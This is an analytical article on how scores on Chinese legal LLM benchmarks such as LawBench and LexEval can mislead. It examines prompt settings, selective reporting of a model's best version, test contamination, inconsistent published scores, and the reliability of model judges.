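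Prompt length may explain some of the drops. With examples, the score of Baichuan-13B-base fell from 15.6 to 1.0 on LexEval's very long similar case questions, and from 21.5 to 4.6 on summaries, where the texts average 1,809 characters. Li and colleagues suspect that long prompts confused some models. But length does not explain every result. Qwen-7B-Chat lost 42.8 points on named entities, where the questions average only 610 characters, while its score barely changed on the much longer charge questions.

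### The choice of example

*LawBench* gives no figures for how much its results varied with the choice of example. It reports that models did better when the instructions described a task in plain language instead of legal jargon.

Using one example for a whole task adds uncertainty to the score. If scores with different examples have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n + s²). For a score of 50 per cent on 500 questions, the first term alone gives a standard error of 2.2 points. If s is 3 points, the total is 3.7, and adding more questions cannot bring it below 3. Only testing with several different examples can reduce the second term. LexEval, whose three examples are also fixed, has the same problem. Li and colleagues did not repeat their runs to estimate the error because running so many models is expensive.

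Researchers can also choose examples for their relevance. *PROSLEX* (2026), a dataset for predicting which Indian statutes apply to a case, compares each statute's description with passages that experts have marked as showing that the statute applies, and puts the two, four or six closest matches per statute into the prompt. These examples supply knowledge, because they show what kind of facts bring a case under each statute. A random example in LawBench, by contrast, covers at most a few of the 118 possible answers in its article prediction task.

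### Newer models need examples less

Recent work, mostly outside law, suggests that examples often hurt models trained to reason. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on school mathematics problems. They used between one and 16 random examples with written-out solutions and averaged each result over ten runs with different examples. Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 83.8 per cent of the problems without examples and at most 74.2 per cent with them. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 88.6 per cent without examples to between 81 and 88 per cent with them when the researchers extracted the answers reliably.

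In these tests, scores with one example depended heavily on how the researchers extracted the answers. Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.0 per cent when a program looked for the marker that the dataset places before each final answer, and 86.9 per cent when the researchers instead prompted the model to give only its final number. The model had solved most of the problems but had not copied the marker. With 16 examples it usually did copy the marker, and the two methods gave 81.1 and 84.5 per cent.

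Pushkin and colleagues argue that examples distract a capable model by making it imitate someone else's style. They cite Mathstral, which scored 81.6 to 83.6 per cent when the examples were solutions it had written itself, far better than with the dataset's own solutions. They conclude that zero-shot prompts are now the fairer baseline for reasoning models. The finding applies only partly to law, because LawBench's examples give just the answer and so do not impose a style of reasoning.

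Choosing examples more carefully does not seem to make them more useful. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested several methods of retrieving suitable examples and found that strong models usually did as well or better with none. It argues that this is because examples mainly align the format of the output, as the LawBench results also suggest. *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in altered versions of the real world, found that nearly all models scored lower with examples. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell from a perfect score to between 88 and 98 per cent.

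Examples still help with some sorting tasks, and much of LawBench consists of sorting tasks. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compared zero-shot prompts with prompts containing four examples on tasks such as sorting news stories by topic. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 typically improved by 1 to 3 per cent, while the small model Qwen3-8B often improved by more than 10 per cent, though it got worse on one task. The boundaries between labels are partly conventional, and a model can learn conventions from examples even if it needs no help with reasoning. LawBench's single example covers only one of the 20 topics in its question-sorting task, and GPT-4's score on that task rose by 0.4 points with the example.

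Zero-shot prompts now seem to be a common choice for testing legal models. *Unilaw-R1* (2025), which introduces a model for legal reasoning, runs both LawBench and LexEval with only the instruction and the question. *LexChain* (2025), a test on Chinese tort cases, also starts from zero-shot prompts and compares them with prompts that set out the steps of a legal analysis but include no solved case.

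Some newer systems add legal sources to the prompt. *Legal-R1* (2026) introduces a model that searches for legal material over several rounds before it answers, and compares it on LexEval and LawBench with other search systems and with general models such as GPT-5.4-Mini. The search is meant to supply legal knowledge that worked examples do not.

A new zero-shot score is therefore best compared with the zero-shot scores in the original papers. For a model like InternLM2-20B, comparing it with one-shot scores would make a difference of 7.27 points, more than the 3.91 points that separated the top two models in LawBench's 2024 edition. Anyone who sees both results before choosing the setting can pick the higher one. If a developer publishes both scores, a large gap between them suggests that the model has trouble with the form of the answers.

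## How can reporting only a model's best version flatter it?

Developers often release a model in several sizes. Alibaba's Qwen-1.5, for example, comes in versions with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Best-of-size reporting shows only the highest-scoring size or version in such a family. Like choosing between zero-shot and one-shot scores after seeing both, this tends to overstate how good the chosen version is, because part of any highest score is luck. A family with more versions has more chances of a high score. Readers may also use a different version from the one whose score they saw.

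### How much of the highest score is luck?

A score of 50 per cent on 500 questions has a standard error of 2.2 points. Suppose a developer has three versions that would each answer 50 per cent of all such questions correctly, and tests each on its own 500 questions. The scores might be 48, 50 and 52, and the developer publishes only the 52. On average, the highest of three such scores is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, standard errors (1.9 points) above the true value. The gain would disappear on new questions.

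The gain from reporting only the best version is smaller when all versions answer the same questions, as they do in a benchmark. An unusually easy set of questions raises every version's score, so it gives none of them an advantage over the others. If the versions' scores have correlation r, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.5, it falls from 1.9 points to 1.3. If all versions always gave identical answers, there would be no gain.

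Averaging over tasks reduces it further, because good luck on one task partly cancels bad luck on another. The average of 20 tasks with 500 questions each has a standard error of at most about 2.2/√20, or 0.5 points. The table shows the expected gain for different numbers of equally good versions.

| Versions tried | One task, separate questions | One task, same questions (r = 0.5) | Average of 20 tasks, same questions (r = 0.5) |
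|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 27 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 0.7 |

When one version is far better than the others, luck adds almost nothing to the reported score, because the developer would have chosen that version anyway. Qwen-1.5-72B scored 56.26 on LawBench without an example and the 14B version scored 46.85, so having three sizes to choose from explains almost none of Qwen's 3.91-point lead over GPT-4.

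### The best InternLM2 for every task

Luck cancels out across tasks only if the developer chooses one version for the whole benchmark. Choosing the best version separately for each task keeps the full gain from every task. The table shows how much this can matter, using the scores of the two sizes of InternLM2 on six LawBench tasks, with and without a worked example.

| Task | 7B, zero-shot | 20B, zero-shot | 7B, one-shot | 20B, one-shot | Highest |
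|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 51.50 | 12.51 | 64.95 | 27.05 | 64.95 |
| Reading comprehension | 47.21 | 33.45 | 61.62 | 70.72 | 70.72 |
| Article from case facts | 63.79 | 69.98 | 64.15 | 73.85 | 73.85 |
| Case analysis | 39.60 | 17.40 | 41.40 | 32.00 | 41.40 |
| Criminal damages | 55.40 | 63.20 | 56.60 | 62.60 | 63.20 |
| Issue topic | 43.80 | 44.20 | 41.80 | 43.20 | 44.20 |
| Average of all 20 tasks | 45.80 | 40.47 | 48.53 | 47.74 | 51.83 |

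With zero-shot prompts, the 7B model was better on twelve tasks and the 20B model on eight. Replacing the 7B model's scores with the 20B model's on those eight tasks adds 7.80 points for criminal damages, 6.19 for finding the article from the facts, 4.00 for dispute focus, 3.08 for prison terms with the article text, and 2.27 for the other four together. The total gain of 23.34 points raises the average over all 20 tasks from 45.80 to 46.96.

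Choosing the best score for each task across both sizes and both kinds of prompt raises the composite to 51.83. Ten of the 20 scores then come from the 20B model with an example, five from the 20B model without one, and five from the 7B model with one. The composite is only half a point below GPT-4's zero-shot 52.35, but no single configuration of InternLM2 scored above 48.53. Both composites are illustrations calculated from the published tables. *LawBench* does not report them and gives a separate average for each size and prompt.

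Some of the differences behind the composite score are real. *LawBench* explains that the 20B model did badly on named entities because it surrounded the names with irrelevant text. The model would probably do the same on new questions. But on issue topics, the two sizes got 219 and 221 of 500 questions right without an example, so choosing the higher scorer is little better than choosing at random. A system that sent each task to the more suitable model could fairly earn a composite score, provided its developer used other questions to choose the models.

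### The version that readers use

ChatLaw, a legal-specific model, has a 13B and a 33B version, built on different general models. The main table of LawBench's 2023 edition shows only the 13B version, which scored 32.76 and came second among the legal models. LexEval's main table shows only the 33B version, which scored 30.0 and also came second among the legal models. Neither version did well on both tests, though a reader of the two tables would conclude that ChatLaw did. The 13B version scored 17.9 on LexEval, fifth of nine legal models, and the 33B version scored 26.14 on LawBench, fifth of the six legal models in the 2024 edition.

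Only the largest version of Qwen-1.5 beat GPT-4, and a law firm may not have the computers to run it. *LawBench* points out that much of the data in legal practice is confidential, and a firm that cannot send client files to an outside company may have to run an open model itself. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen-1.5-72B needs about 144 gigabytes of memory and the 7B version about 14. The 7B version scored 41.41 on LawBench, nearly 15 points below the 72B version and 11 below GPT-4.

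### What the main tables leave out

The main table in the 2024 edition of *LawBench* shows eight of the 21 models, each of which scored highest on at least one task in one of the two prompt settings. The table does not strictly report only the best size of each model, since it includes both sizes of InternLM2. But it leaves out Qwen-1.5-14B, which came third overall, and includes LexiLaw, which came fourteenth, because LexiLaw was best at finding the article of law that fits a scenario.

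First place on a single task is also partly luck. InternLM2-20B came first at identifying issue topics with 221 correct answers, one more than GPT-4. It also came first at predicting prison terms when given the article text, scoring 83.19 to GPT-4's 81.91. With an example in the prompt, GPT-4 came first on both tasks.

For the 2023 edition of LawBench, Fei and colleagues divided the 51 models into multilingual, Chinese-oriented and legal-specific groups and published a table of the two best in each. StableBeluga2 came third overall but is missing from the table because GPT-4 and ChatGPT took the two multilingual places. According to the caption, one-shot prompts gave better results than zero-shot ones. This is true of four of the six models shown, but both legal models scored lower with one-shot prompts.

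Fei and colleagues also compared different sizes of the same models in 2023. With an example in the prompt, larger versions usually scored higher and abstained less, although ChatLaw was an exception. Without an example, the results were mixed. The 70B chat version of Meta's LLaMA-2 scored 14.71, only slightly more than the 13B version's 14.64. Readers therefore cannot safely assume that the largest version is the best, or estimate a small version's score from a large one's.

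Li and colleagues print one table of the 15 best of LexEval's 38 models for zero-shot prompts and another of the ten best for prompts with three examples, so some models appear only in the setting that suited them better. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat is ninth in the second table, with 32.6, but is missing from the first because it came 23rd without examples, with 23.3. ChatLaw-33B appears only in the first table because its score fell from 30.0 to 22.4 with examples.

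Of the legal-specific models in LAiW, the experts judged only the four with the highest automatic scores. A legal model that gave good advice in different words from the reference answer might have scored too low to be included, so the experts' comparison was unlikely to reveal that the automatic scores undervalued it.

These omissions do limited harm because the complete results are available. The LexEval paper and both editions of LawBench give every model's scores in appendices, and the 2024 LawBench appendix also groups the models by size. Dai and colleagues also published the automatic scores of all 18 models. But anyone who quotes only the main tables repeats the selection and leaves out the scores needed to correct it.

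### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Readers cannot correct for the selection if a developer never publishes the other scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found this happening on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The Arena then estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

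Singh and colleagues examined data on 243 models and about two million of these contests. The Arena let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The Arena did not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one the public could use.

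Reporting only the best of several versions inflates scores, including those of legal models. In a simulation, a weaker family of models with several private versions overtook a stronger family that had entered only one. The paper describing the simulation is inconsistent about the size of the gain, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

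Singh and colleagues' test on the live site is better evidence. They entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling the organisers that the entries were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. On the Arena's scale, a 17-point lead means winning about 52 per cent of direct contests. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was ordinary noise, but a company free to publish only the higher score would have gained four places. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

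One pair of identical entries shows that the bias exists, but not how large it usually is. The paper discloses that many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. They therefore have an interest in criticizing the leaderboard, but that does not explain why two copies of one model received different scores.

Testing more private versions gives a company more attempts and also more prompts it can use to train its models for the test. When the researchers tested three private versions instead of one, their share of the prompts entered on the site rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 per cent. The model's win rate on a test set of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks.

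*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) repeats these findings and concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive a model is to typical users, not how well it performs in long and consequential tasks. That may be true, but private testing is not evidence for it, because choosing the best of 27 versions would also inflate scores on a bar examination.

LawBench and LexEval are more exposed to hidden selection than the Arena in one respect, because their questions and answer keys are public and a developer can test any number of unreleased versions without anyone else knowing. The two benchmarks' published results mostly cover models that other organisations had already released, so hidden selection is a greater concern for scores that developers report for their own new models. Among equally good versions, luck alone would add less than a point to the best version's 20-task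 average even after 27 attempts, but adjusting the training after each attempt could add much more.

### When the best score is the right one to report

Saving space is a good reason to keep the main table short, since LawBench's full 2024 results contain 840 task scores (21 models, 20 tasks and two kinds of prompt) and LexEval's contain 1,748. The best score is also the right one for deciding whether any current model can do a task. Someone who can use every version at the same price would choose the best one anyway, and when that version is far ahead of the others, selecting it hardly inflates its score.

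None of this justifies comparing the best of one family's five versions with another family's only version, or quoting the largest model's score to people who will run the smallest. A table of the average score for each model size would prevent the second mistake and need only 21 rows for LawBench.

A developer can prevent this bias by choosing which version to report before seeing the score it will publish. It could announce in advance that it will report its largest version with zero-shot prompts. Under that rule, InternLM2's reported score would have been 40.47, eight points below its best. It could also choose a version using half of the questions and report that version's score on the other half. This gives an unbiased score but modestly raises the standard error, from 2.2 to 3.2 points on a 500-question task at 50 per cent accuracy. For Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues recommend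 permanently publishing every result, including those of private versions, and limiting each company to a fixed number of private versions, such as three at a time.

Confidence intervals show whether the gap between two versions is more than noise. When both versions have answered the same questions, the interval should be paired, based only on the questions that exactly one version got right. If only the first version was right on b of n questions and only the second on c, the difference between their scores is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

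InternLM2-20B got 316 criminal damages questions right without an example and the 7B model got 277, a difference of 7.8 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95 per cent interval from 1.7 to 13.9 points. If the 20B model alone had been right on 70 questions and the 7B model alone on 31, the paired interval would run from 3.9 to 11.7 points, which would be much stronger evidence that the 20B model was better at this task.

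Readers could calculate such intervals, because the LawBench team released the models' replies and Li and colleagues released the raw answers of all 38 LexEval models. But an ordinary interval does not allow for selection. If a developer compares three versions with the same rival and reports the most favourable result, each interval should extend about 2.4 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96.

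## Do higher scores mean that a model is more reliable?

A very low score is good evidence that a model is unreliable. The models that averaged below 20 on LawBench often replied in English or in meaningless characters, so nobody could have relied on them for legal work. Among strong models, the link between score and reliability is much weaker, because their scores on the older suites have moved close together and a developer can raise a model's score without making it a better adviser.

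### Where newer models stand

LAiW's leaderboard ends in January 2024, so the evidence on newer models comes mainly from LexEval and LawBench. *LegalOne* reports LexEval results for seven newer general models: GPT-5, Kimi-K2-thinking, GLM-4.7, two DeepSeek models and two Qwen3 models. The table compares the range of their scores with GPT-4's scores in the original LexEval paper.

| Level | GPT-4, original paper | Lowest of the seven | Highest of the seven |
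|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 27.8 | 49.64 | 63.78 |
| Understanding | 79.8 | 85.61 | 88.75 |
| Logic inference | 59.9 | 72.86 | 76.41 |
| Discrimination | 37.5 | 29.60 | 42.90 |
| Generation | 23.2 (ROUGE-L) | 66.88 (model judge) | 73.50 (model judge) |
| Ethic | 65.4 | 59.70 | 73.43 |
| All 23 tasks | 52.4 | 68.05 | 72.81 |

Five of the seven averages lie within 1.4 points of each other. The sampling error of such an average is roughly half a point, so the order of these five means little. Strong models still differ on the memorization tasks but no longer on the understanding tasks. On discrimination and ethics, the same five models scored below GPT-4's result from the original paper. They may be no better at comparing cases or spotting prejudice, but the strict marking of questions with several correct options is at least as likely to explain their lower scores.

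The ranking of two models can also change from one test to another. GPT-5 scored 3.7 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 on LexEval but 5.1 points lower on JEC-QA, a collection of judicial examination questions.

Average scores on LawBench have risen slowly. *Legal-R1* gives 62.40 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview and 54.83 for GPT-5.4-Mini, compared with 56.26 for Qwen-1.5-72B in 2024. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests more of the well-known models, but only on three LawBench tasks. It also tests them on ChJGBench, a newer set of 3,462 real criminal, civil and administrative cases. The table shows the models' scores, from 0 to 100, for finding the right articles of law, naming the charge and predicting the prison term.

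| Model | LawBench: articles | LawBench: charge | LawBench: prison term | ChJGBench: articles | ChJGBench: charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom-Interrogatory | 32.8 | 35.1 | 80.4 | 15.8 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2 | 53.7 | 83.7 | 31.5 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.5 | 60.7 | 85.7 | 46.1 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.1 | 60.6 | 89.1 | 42.2 | 96.9 |
| Grok-4 | 84.4 | 55.3 | 88.5 | 49.9 | 97.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.1 | 56.1 | 88.3 | 42.2 | 97.5 |
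| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.8 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 54.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.9 | 63.7 | 82.2 | 64.4 | 97.1 |

Models that name the charge correctly in about 97 per cent of ChJGBench's cases score only 55 to 64 on LawBench's version of the task. LawBench has more cases with several charges, and perhaps rarer charges, but its scoring program probably lowers the scores too. The program collects every charge named in a reply, so a model that explains why a case is robbery and not theft loses points for mentioning theft. On prison terms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored below Wisdom-Interrogatory, a small legal model from 2023, which is further evidence that the task does little to distinguish good models from weak ones.

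LawBench and ChJGBench both measure how well a model finds the applicable articles of law, but their rankings of the six large models are almost uncorrelated (rank correlation about −0.06). Gemini 3 Pro came first of the six on ChJGBench and fifth on LawBench, where the much smaller Qwen3-8B beat it. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, but a buyer who relied on LawBench's article task would not have chosen the best model for ChJGBench's cases.

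Newer tests of written work do find differences between strong models. *LexRubric* (2026) grades answers to open-ended Chinese legal tasks against rubrics, which list the points that a good answer must contain. It resamples the test questions 20,000 times to check which gaps between 18 models could be due to chance. The 95 per cent interval for the difference excluded zero in 143 of the 153 pairs of models, and 141 differences remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

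*DLawBench* (2026) tests models in multi-turn consultations. For legal reasoning in its Chinese-law consultations, DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode scored 0.385 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.304, on a scale of 0 to 1. On LexEval, which is scored from 0 to 100, the two models were 0.16 points apart, although that comparison may have used a different mode of DeepSeek-V3.2.

### One model, two published scores

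Comparing models across papers is risky, because two papers can publish very different scores for the same model on the same test.

| Model | Test | One published score | Another published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | LexEval, all tasks | 60.06 (*LegalOne*) | 18.04 (*Legal-R1*) |
| LegalOne-8B | LexEval, all tasks | 71.19 (*LegalOne*) | 35.30 (*Legal-R1*) |
| GPT-4 | LawBench, named entities | 76.60 (*LawBench*) | 26.86 (*InternLM-Law*) |
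| Qwen-1.5-72B | LawBench, proofreading | 35.01 (*LawBench*) | 26.91 (*InternLM-Law*) |

The 42-point gap between the two scores for Qwen3-8B is far too large to be chance. The two teams graded the writing tasks differently, but those tasks contributed only 10.5 points to the 60.06 in *LegalOne*, so they cannot explain the gap. Different weighting cannot explain it either. The model scored at least 29.77 on each of LexEval's six levels in *LegalOne*, so no weighted average of those scores could be as low as the other team's score of about 18.

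The scoring program used for *Legal-R1* probably could not read many of Qwen3-8B's answers. The paper gives the model 24.70 on LawBench, although Qwen-1.5-7B, a much older model of similar size, had scored 41.41. When a model judge graded the LawBench answers instead, Qwen3-8B gained 15.5 points and GPT-5.4-Mini gained 8.0. Further training without access to legal sources raised Qwen3-8B's LexEval score from 18.04 to 55.51 but its LawBench score by only 1.5 points. A large gain in legal knowledge should have helped on both tests.

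If this explanation is right, part of Legal-R1's lead over its base model comes from answering in the expected form. This problem is less likely to affect the comparison with GPT-5.4-Mini, which Legal-R1 beat by 3.4 points on average.

The difference between GPT-4's two scores for named entities is simpler to explain, because the lower one, 26.86 in *InternLM-Law*, is almost certainly a printing error. The other 19 zero-shot scores that *InternLM-Law* gives for GPT-4 match those in *LawBench* to two decimal places. So does the average of 52.35, which would have been 49.87 if the score for named entities were 26.86. A real run could in principle score that low, because the scoring program needs the reply in a particular layout. Qwen-1.5-7B scored 20.83 on this task without a worked example and 61.40 with one. But GPT-4 scored 76.78 when the LawBench team repeated the test at temperature 0.

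*LawBench* gives Qwen-1.5-72B the same proofreading score, 35.01, with and without a worked example. The score without the example is probably an error, apparently copied from the one-shot column. *InternLM-Law* gives 26.91 without the example and 35.01 with it, and its overall average of 55.85 is consistent with the lower score. Correcting the error reduces Qwen's lead over GPT-4 from 3.91 points to 3.50.

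A fifth disagreement may concern two different models. *InternLM-Law* reports a score of 43.96 for DISC-Law-7B on finding articles in LawBench, while *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* reports 5.4 for DISC-LawLLM-7B. The names could refer to different releases from the same team, but a reader cannot check this without the exact version, the prompt and the raw replies.

### Training on the test

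Contamination means that a model saw the test questions, or close copies of them, during training. The most suspicious score on any of the four suites is Fuzi-Mingcha's 97.59 on LawBench's reading comprehension task, where the next best of the 21 models scored 66.47. The task is scored by the words an answer shares with the annotators' answer, so a model can reach 97.59 only by reproducing their wording nearly every time.

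Fei and colleagues offer two explanations for Fuzi-Mingcha's score on this task. Its training data included similar tasks, which could have taught it how these annotators chose their answers, and may also have included the test questions themselves. If it learned how the annotators chose, the skill is real but might not carry over to documents from another source. The score shows almost nothing about reading if the model had already seen the questions. Had Fuzi-Mingcha scored 66.47 on this task, as Qwen-1.5-72B did, its overall average would have been 31.49 instead of 33.05, and ChatLaw-13B would have ranked first among the legal models.

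Training on the same sources as a test has since become common. Hou and colleagues list CAIL, LAIC and JEC-QA among the training sources of both LawGPT and InternLM-Law, and they also list LawBench for InternLM-Law. *InternLM-Law* reports 20,000 training examples for each of LawBench's 20 tasks, nearly all from the sources that the LawBench team had used. The two examination tasks therefore have 40,000 examples from JEC-QA, which contains 26,365 questions according to Hu and colleagues, so the developers must have used some questions more than once. In describing their data processing, the developers mention no step to exclude LawBench's test questions.

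InternLM-Law, which has 7 billion parameters, scored 67.71 on LawBench, five points above DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview's score in 2026. Its gains over its base model were largest on tasks with a fixed set of labels or a narrow form of answer. Its score rose from 36.32 to 88.89 on trigger words and from 43.20 to 83.80 on argument mining, but only from 19.32 to 23.17 on consultation. Its training included these same tasks, whether or not it included the test questions.

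The InternLM-Law team also published two comparisons showing that a LawBench score can be a poor guide to a model's other abilities. In the first, the developers trained the model on legal data alone. Its LawBench score rose from 45.80 to 67.32, but its score on CMMLU, a test of general knowledge in Chinese, fell from 63.03 to 44.29, and its score on a test of Chinese idioms fell from 77.72 to 41.58.

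The other comparison is between two versions of the finished model, one with only the first stage of training and one that also had a second stage with 20,000 higher-quality examples.

| Version | LawBench, zero-shot | Wins against GPT-4: all | Legal advice | Case analysis | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 68.13 | 7.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Both stages | 67.71 | 46.7% | 87.5% | 32.5% | 20.0% |

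The two versions have almost equal LawBench scores, but one won six times as many comparisons on open questions. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and the developers had also used it to write part of the second-stage training data, so some of the difference may come from a bias towards its own style. Still, the version with the slightly higher LawBench score gave much worse advice in GPT-4's judgment.

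Hu and colleagues warn that contamination may also make LexEval's results unfair, because much of its material came from public sources. *Legal-R1* removed training examples that shared sequences of words with the benchmarks. This catches copies but misses paraphrased questions, and it cannot remove anything the base model had already been trained on.

### Would the model give the same answer again?

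Models with the same average score can differ in consistency, depending on how their errors are spread across the questions. Let pᵢ be the probability that a model answers question i correctly on any one run. The expected score is the mean of the pᵢ, and the expected share of questions that change between right and wrong from one run to the next is the mean of 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). A model that always answers the same 80 per cent of questions correctly and always fails the rest scores 80, and none of its results change. A model with an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly also has an expected score of 80, but on average 32 per cent of its results change from one run to the next.

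LawBench compares only average scores when it tests the effect of temperature. GPT-4's zero-shot average was 52.35 at temperature 0.7 and 53.09 at temperature 0, and ChatGPT's rose from 42.15 to 43.96. GPT-4 scored higher at temperature 0 on 17 of the 20 tasks, so the small gain is probably real. A lower temperature makes the model less likely to pick an improbable word that spoils an answer.

It is much harder to tell how many individual answers switched between right and wrong. GPT-4 answered 276 of the 500 knowledge questions correctly at 0.7 and 273 at 0, so anywhere from 3 to 451 answers could have switched. The small net changes in the scores narrow this range somewhat. If a share f of 500 answers switches, with either direction equally likely, the net change in the score has a standard deviation of √(f/500). On the five tasks that LawBench scores by accuracy, GPT-4's score moved by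 between 0.6 and 1.2 points, which would be typical if about 4 per cent of answers had switched. With only five tasks, however, anything from about 1.5 to 23 per cent would fit. Comparing the replies question by question would show how many switched.

Repeating a question tests only one kind of consistency. JudiFair, the fairness benchmark that changes one attribute of a case at a time, comes closer to what a court would need. Hu and colleagues explain that it turns 1,100 judicial documents into 177,100 versions by altering details that legal experts have labelled. Inconsistency is the share of cases in which the model's decision changes when only one legally irrelevant detail does. Bias is a change in a consistent direction, which the researchers estimate by regression across versions of the same case. A model that randomly shortens some women's sentences and lengthens others is inconsistent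 but not necessarily biased. To interpret the inconsistency figure, one would also want to know how often the decision changes when the model reads the same text twice.

### When caution counts as failure

LawBench's abstention rate, the only figure in the four suites that looks like a measure of caution, also counts some confident wrong answers. *LawBench* attributes the high abstention rates on charge prediction to models naming charges that deviated from the correct ones. If a model confidently names a crime that does not exist, the scoring program finds no charge from its list in the reply and records an abstention.

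The abstention count can also miss genuine caution. Suppose a model replies that the answer is A if the couple had registered their marriage and B if they had not. The program finds two letters and marks the reply wrong without recording an abstention.

A model can judge well when to answer only if it is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is 90 per cent confident in each of 100 answers and gets 60 of them right, it is overconfident. A calibrated model would be useful even with modest accuracy, because a lawyer could check only the answers with low confidence. None of the four suites has models report their confidence.

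Their scoring also discourages caution. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A model whose chance of being right is p expects p − k(1 − p) points from answering, so it should answer only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With k = 3, the threshold is 75 per cent. In all the multiple-choice tasks above, k is 0, so a model should always guess. If it declined 100 four-option questions out of 500 because it could do no better than chance on them, its score would be about five percentage points lower than if it had guessed.

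A careful lawyer who lacks facts usually asks for them. *DLawBench* scores information gathering separately from legal reasoning, which single-turn questions cannot do. In its Chinese-law consultations, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview scored 0.612 for information gathering and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.538. The gap was much wider for legal reasoning, where they scored 0.480 and 0.304 respectively.

### Invented and outdated statutes

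*CLaw* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of whether models know Chinese statutes precisely enough to cite them. It covers all 306 national statutes in every available version, 424 versions in total, divided into 64,849 entries down to the level of subparagraphs. In one task, the model must identify a provision's location in a given version of a law. In another, it receives the location and must recite the text.

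The dates matter because legislatures amend laws. Xu and colleagues point out that LawBench and LexEval often cite an article without specifying the version. LawBench would therefore barely penalise a model that recited a repealed version differing from the current one by a single number.

The best of ten models, Doubao-1.5-Pro, named the right article 58.8 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 reached 56.1 per cent, DeepSeek-R1 55.8 and Qwen2.5-Max 24.1, and the six models from outside China all did worse. When the models also had to name the right paragraph, their average accuracy fell to about a third of its level for articles. Chinese judgments often have to cite the exact subparagraph, so a model with a good general idea of the law may still be unable to support its conclusion properly.

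Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o1 frequently cited provisions that had been repealed or had never existed. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best models on the task, mixed text from different articles, made small alterations that changed the legal meaning, and sometimes invented whole provisions. The small alterations are especially dangerous because they are harder to notice than an article that does not exist, and one changed condition of liability could lose a client's case.

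In the same experiment, OpenAI's o1 scored lowest, partly because it often said that it could not give the answer. A low score can therefore hide a model's tendency to decline rather than invent an answer. Suppose that one model gets 59 citations right out of 100 and gives 41 false ones, while another gets 20 right and declines the other 80. The first scores 39 points higher on accuracy, but if each false citation lost a point, the second would win by 20 to 18. Unlike the second model, o1 also made up provisions. Xu and colleagues plan to add an abstention rate, which would help to separate declining to answer from making answers up.

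Letting a model search for the law reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *Legal-R1*, the search retrieved the right provision for 81 per cent of 769 questions about particular provisions, compared with 78 per cent for a standard keyword search. A model wrote the questions from the provisions and other benchmark material, so real clients' questions would probably be harder. In the 19 per cent of cases where the search failed, the model must either notice that the provision is missing or answer without it, and an average score does not show which it does.

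### Who checks the model judge?

Language models now grade much of the written work in legal tests, because word overlap is a poor measure of legal quality. Hu and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem, since a model that is bad at legal reasoning may not detect bad reasoning in the answers it grades. The usual check is to have people grade some of the same answers and compare the results.

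The second part of *CLaw*, by Xu and colleagues, uses 254 Guiding Cases, which China's Supreme People's Court publishes as references for other courts. A model answers the central question in a case, and a judge model rates the answer from 0 to 100 using a rubric that legal experts helped to write. The rubric covers the rigour of the reasoning, the accuracy of the law, concision, structure and clarity. Three legal experts also rated answers to 20 of the cases. The judge model's ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with the experts' ratings, while the experts' correlation with each other was 0.96.

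This is good agreement, but the judge was clearly less consistent than another expert would have been. The sample is also small. If the 0.82 rests on 20 ratings, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.59 to 0.93, though it would be narrower if the experts rated several answers per case. Correlation also doesn't measure leniency. A judge that added 20 points to every answer would have the same correlation with the experts, so the check is better evidence for the ranking of the models than for any claim that an answer is good enough to use.

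*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* reports a test of Gemini 3 Pro as a judge of which of two models had reasoned more helpfully and with fewer factual errors. Gemini agreed with the combined verdict of human annotators in 84 per cent of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.756. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. These figures imply a pₑ of about 0.34, roughly what one would expect if the three possible verdicts (win, tie and loss) were equally common.

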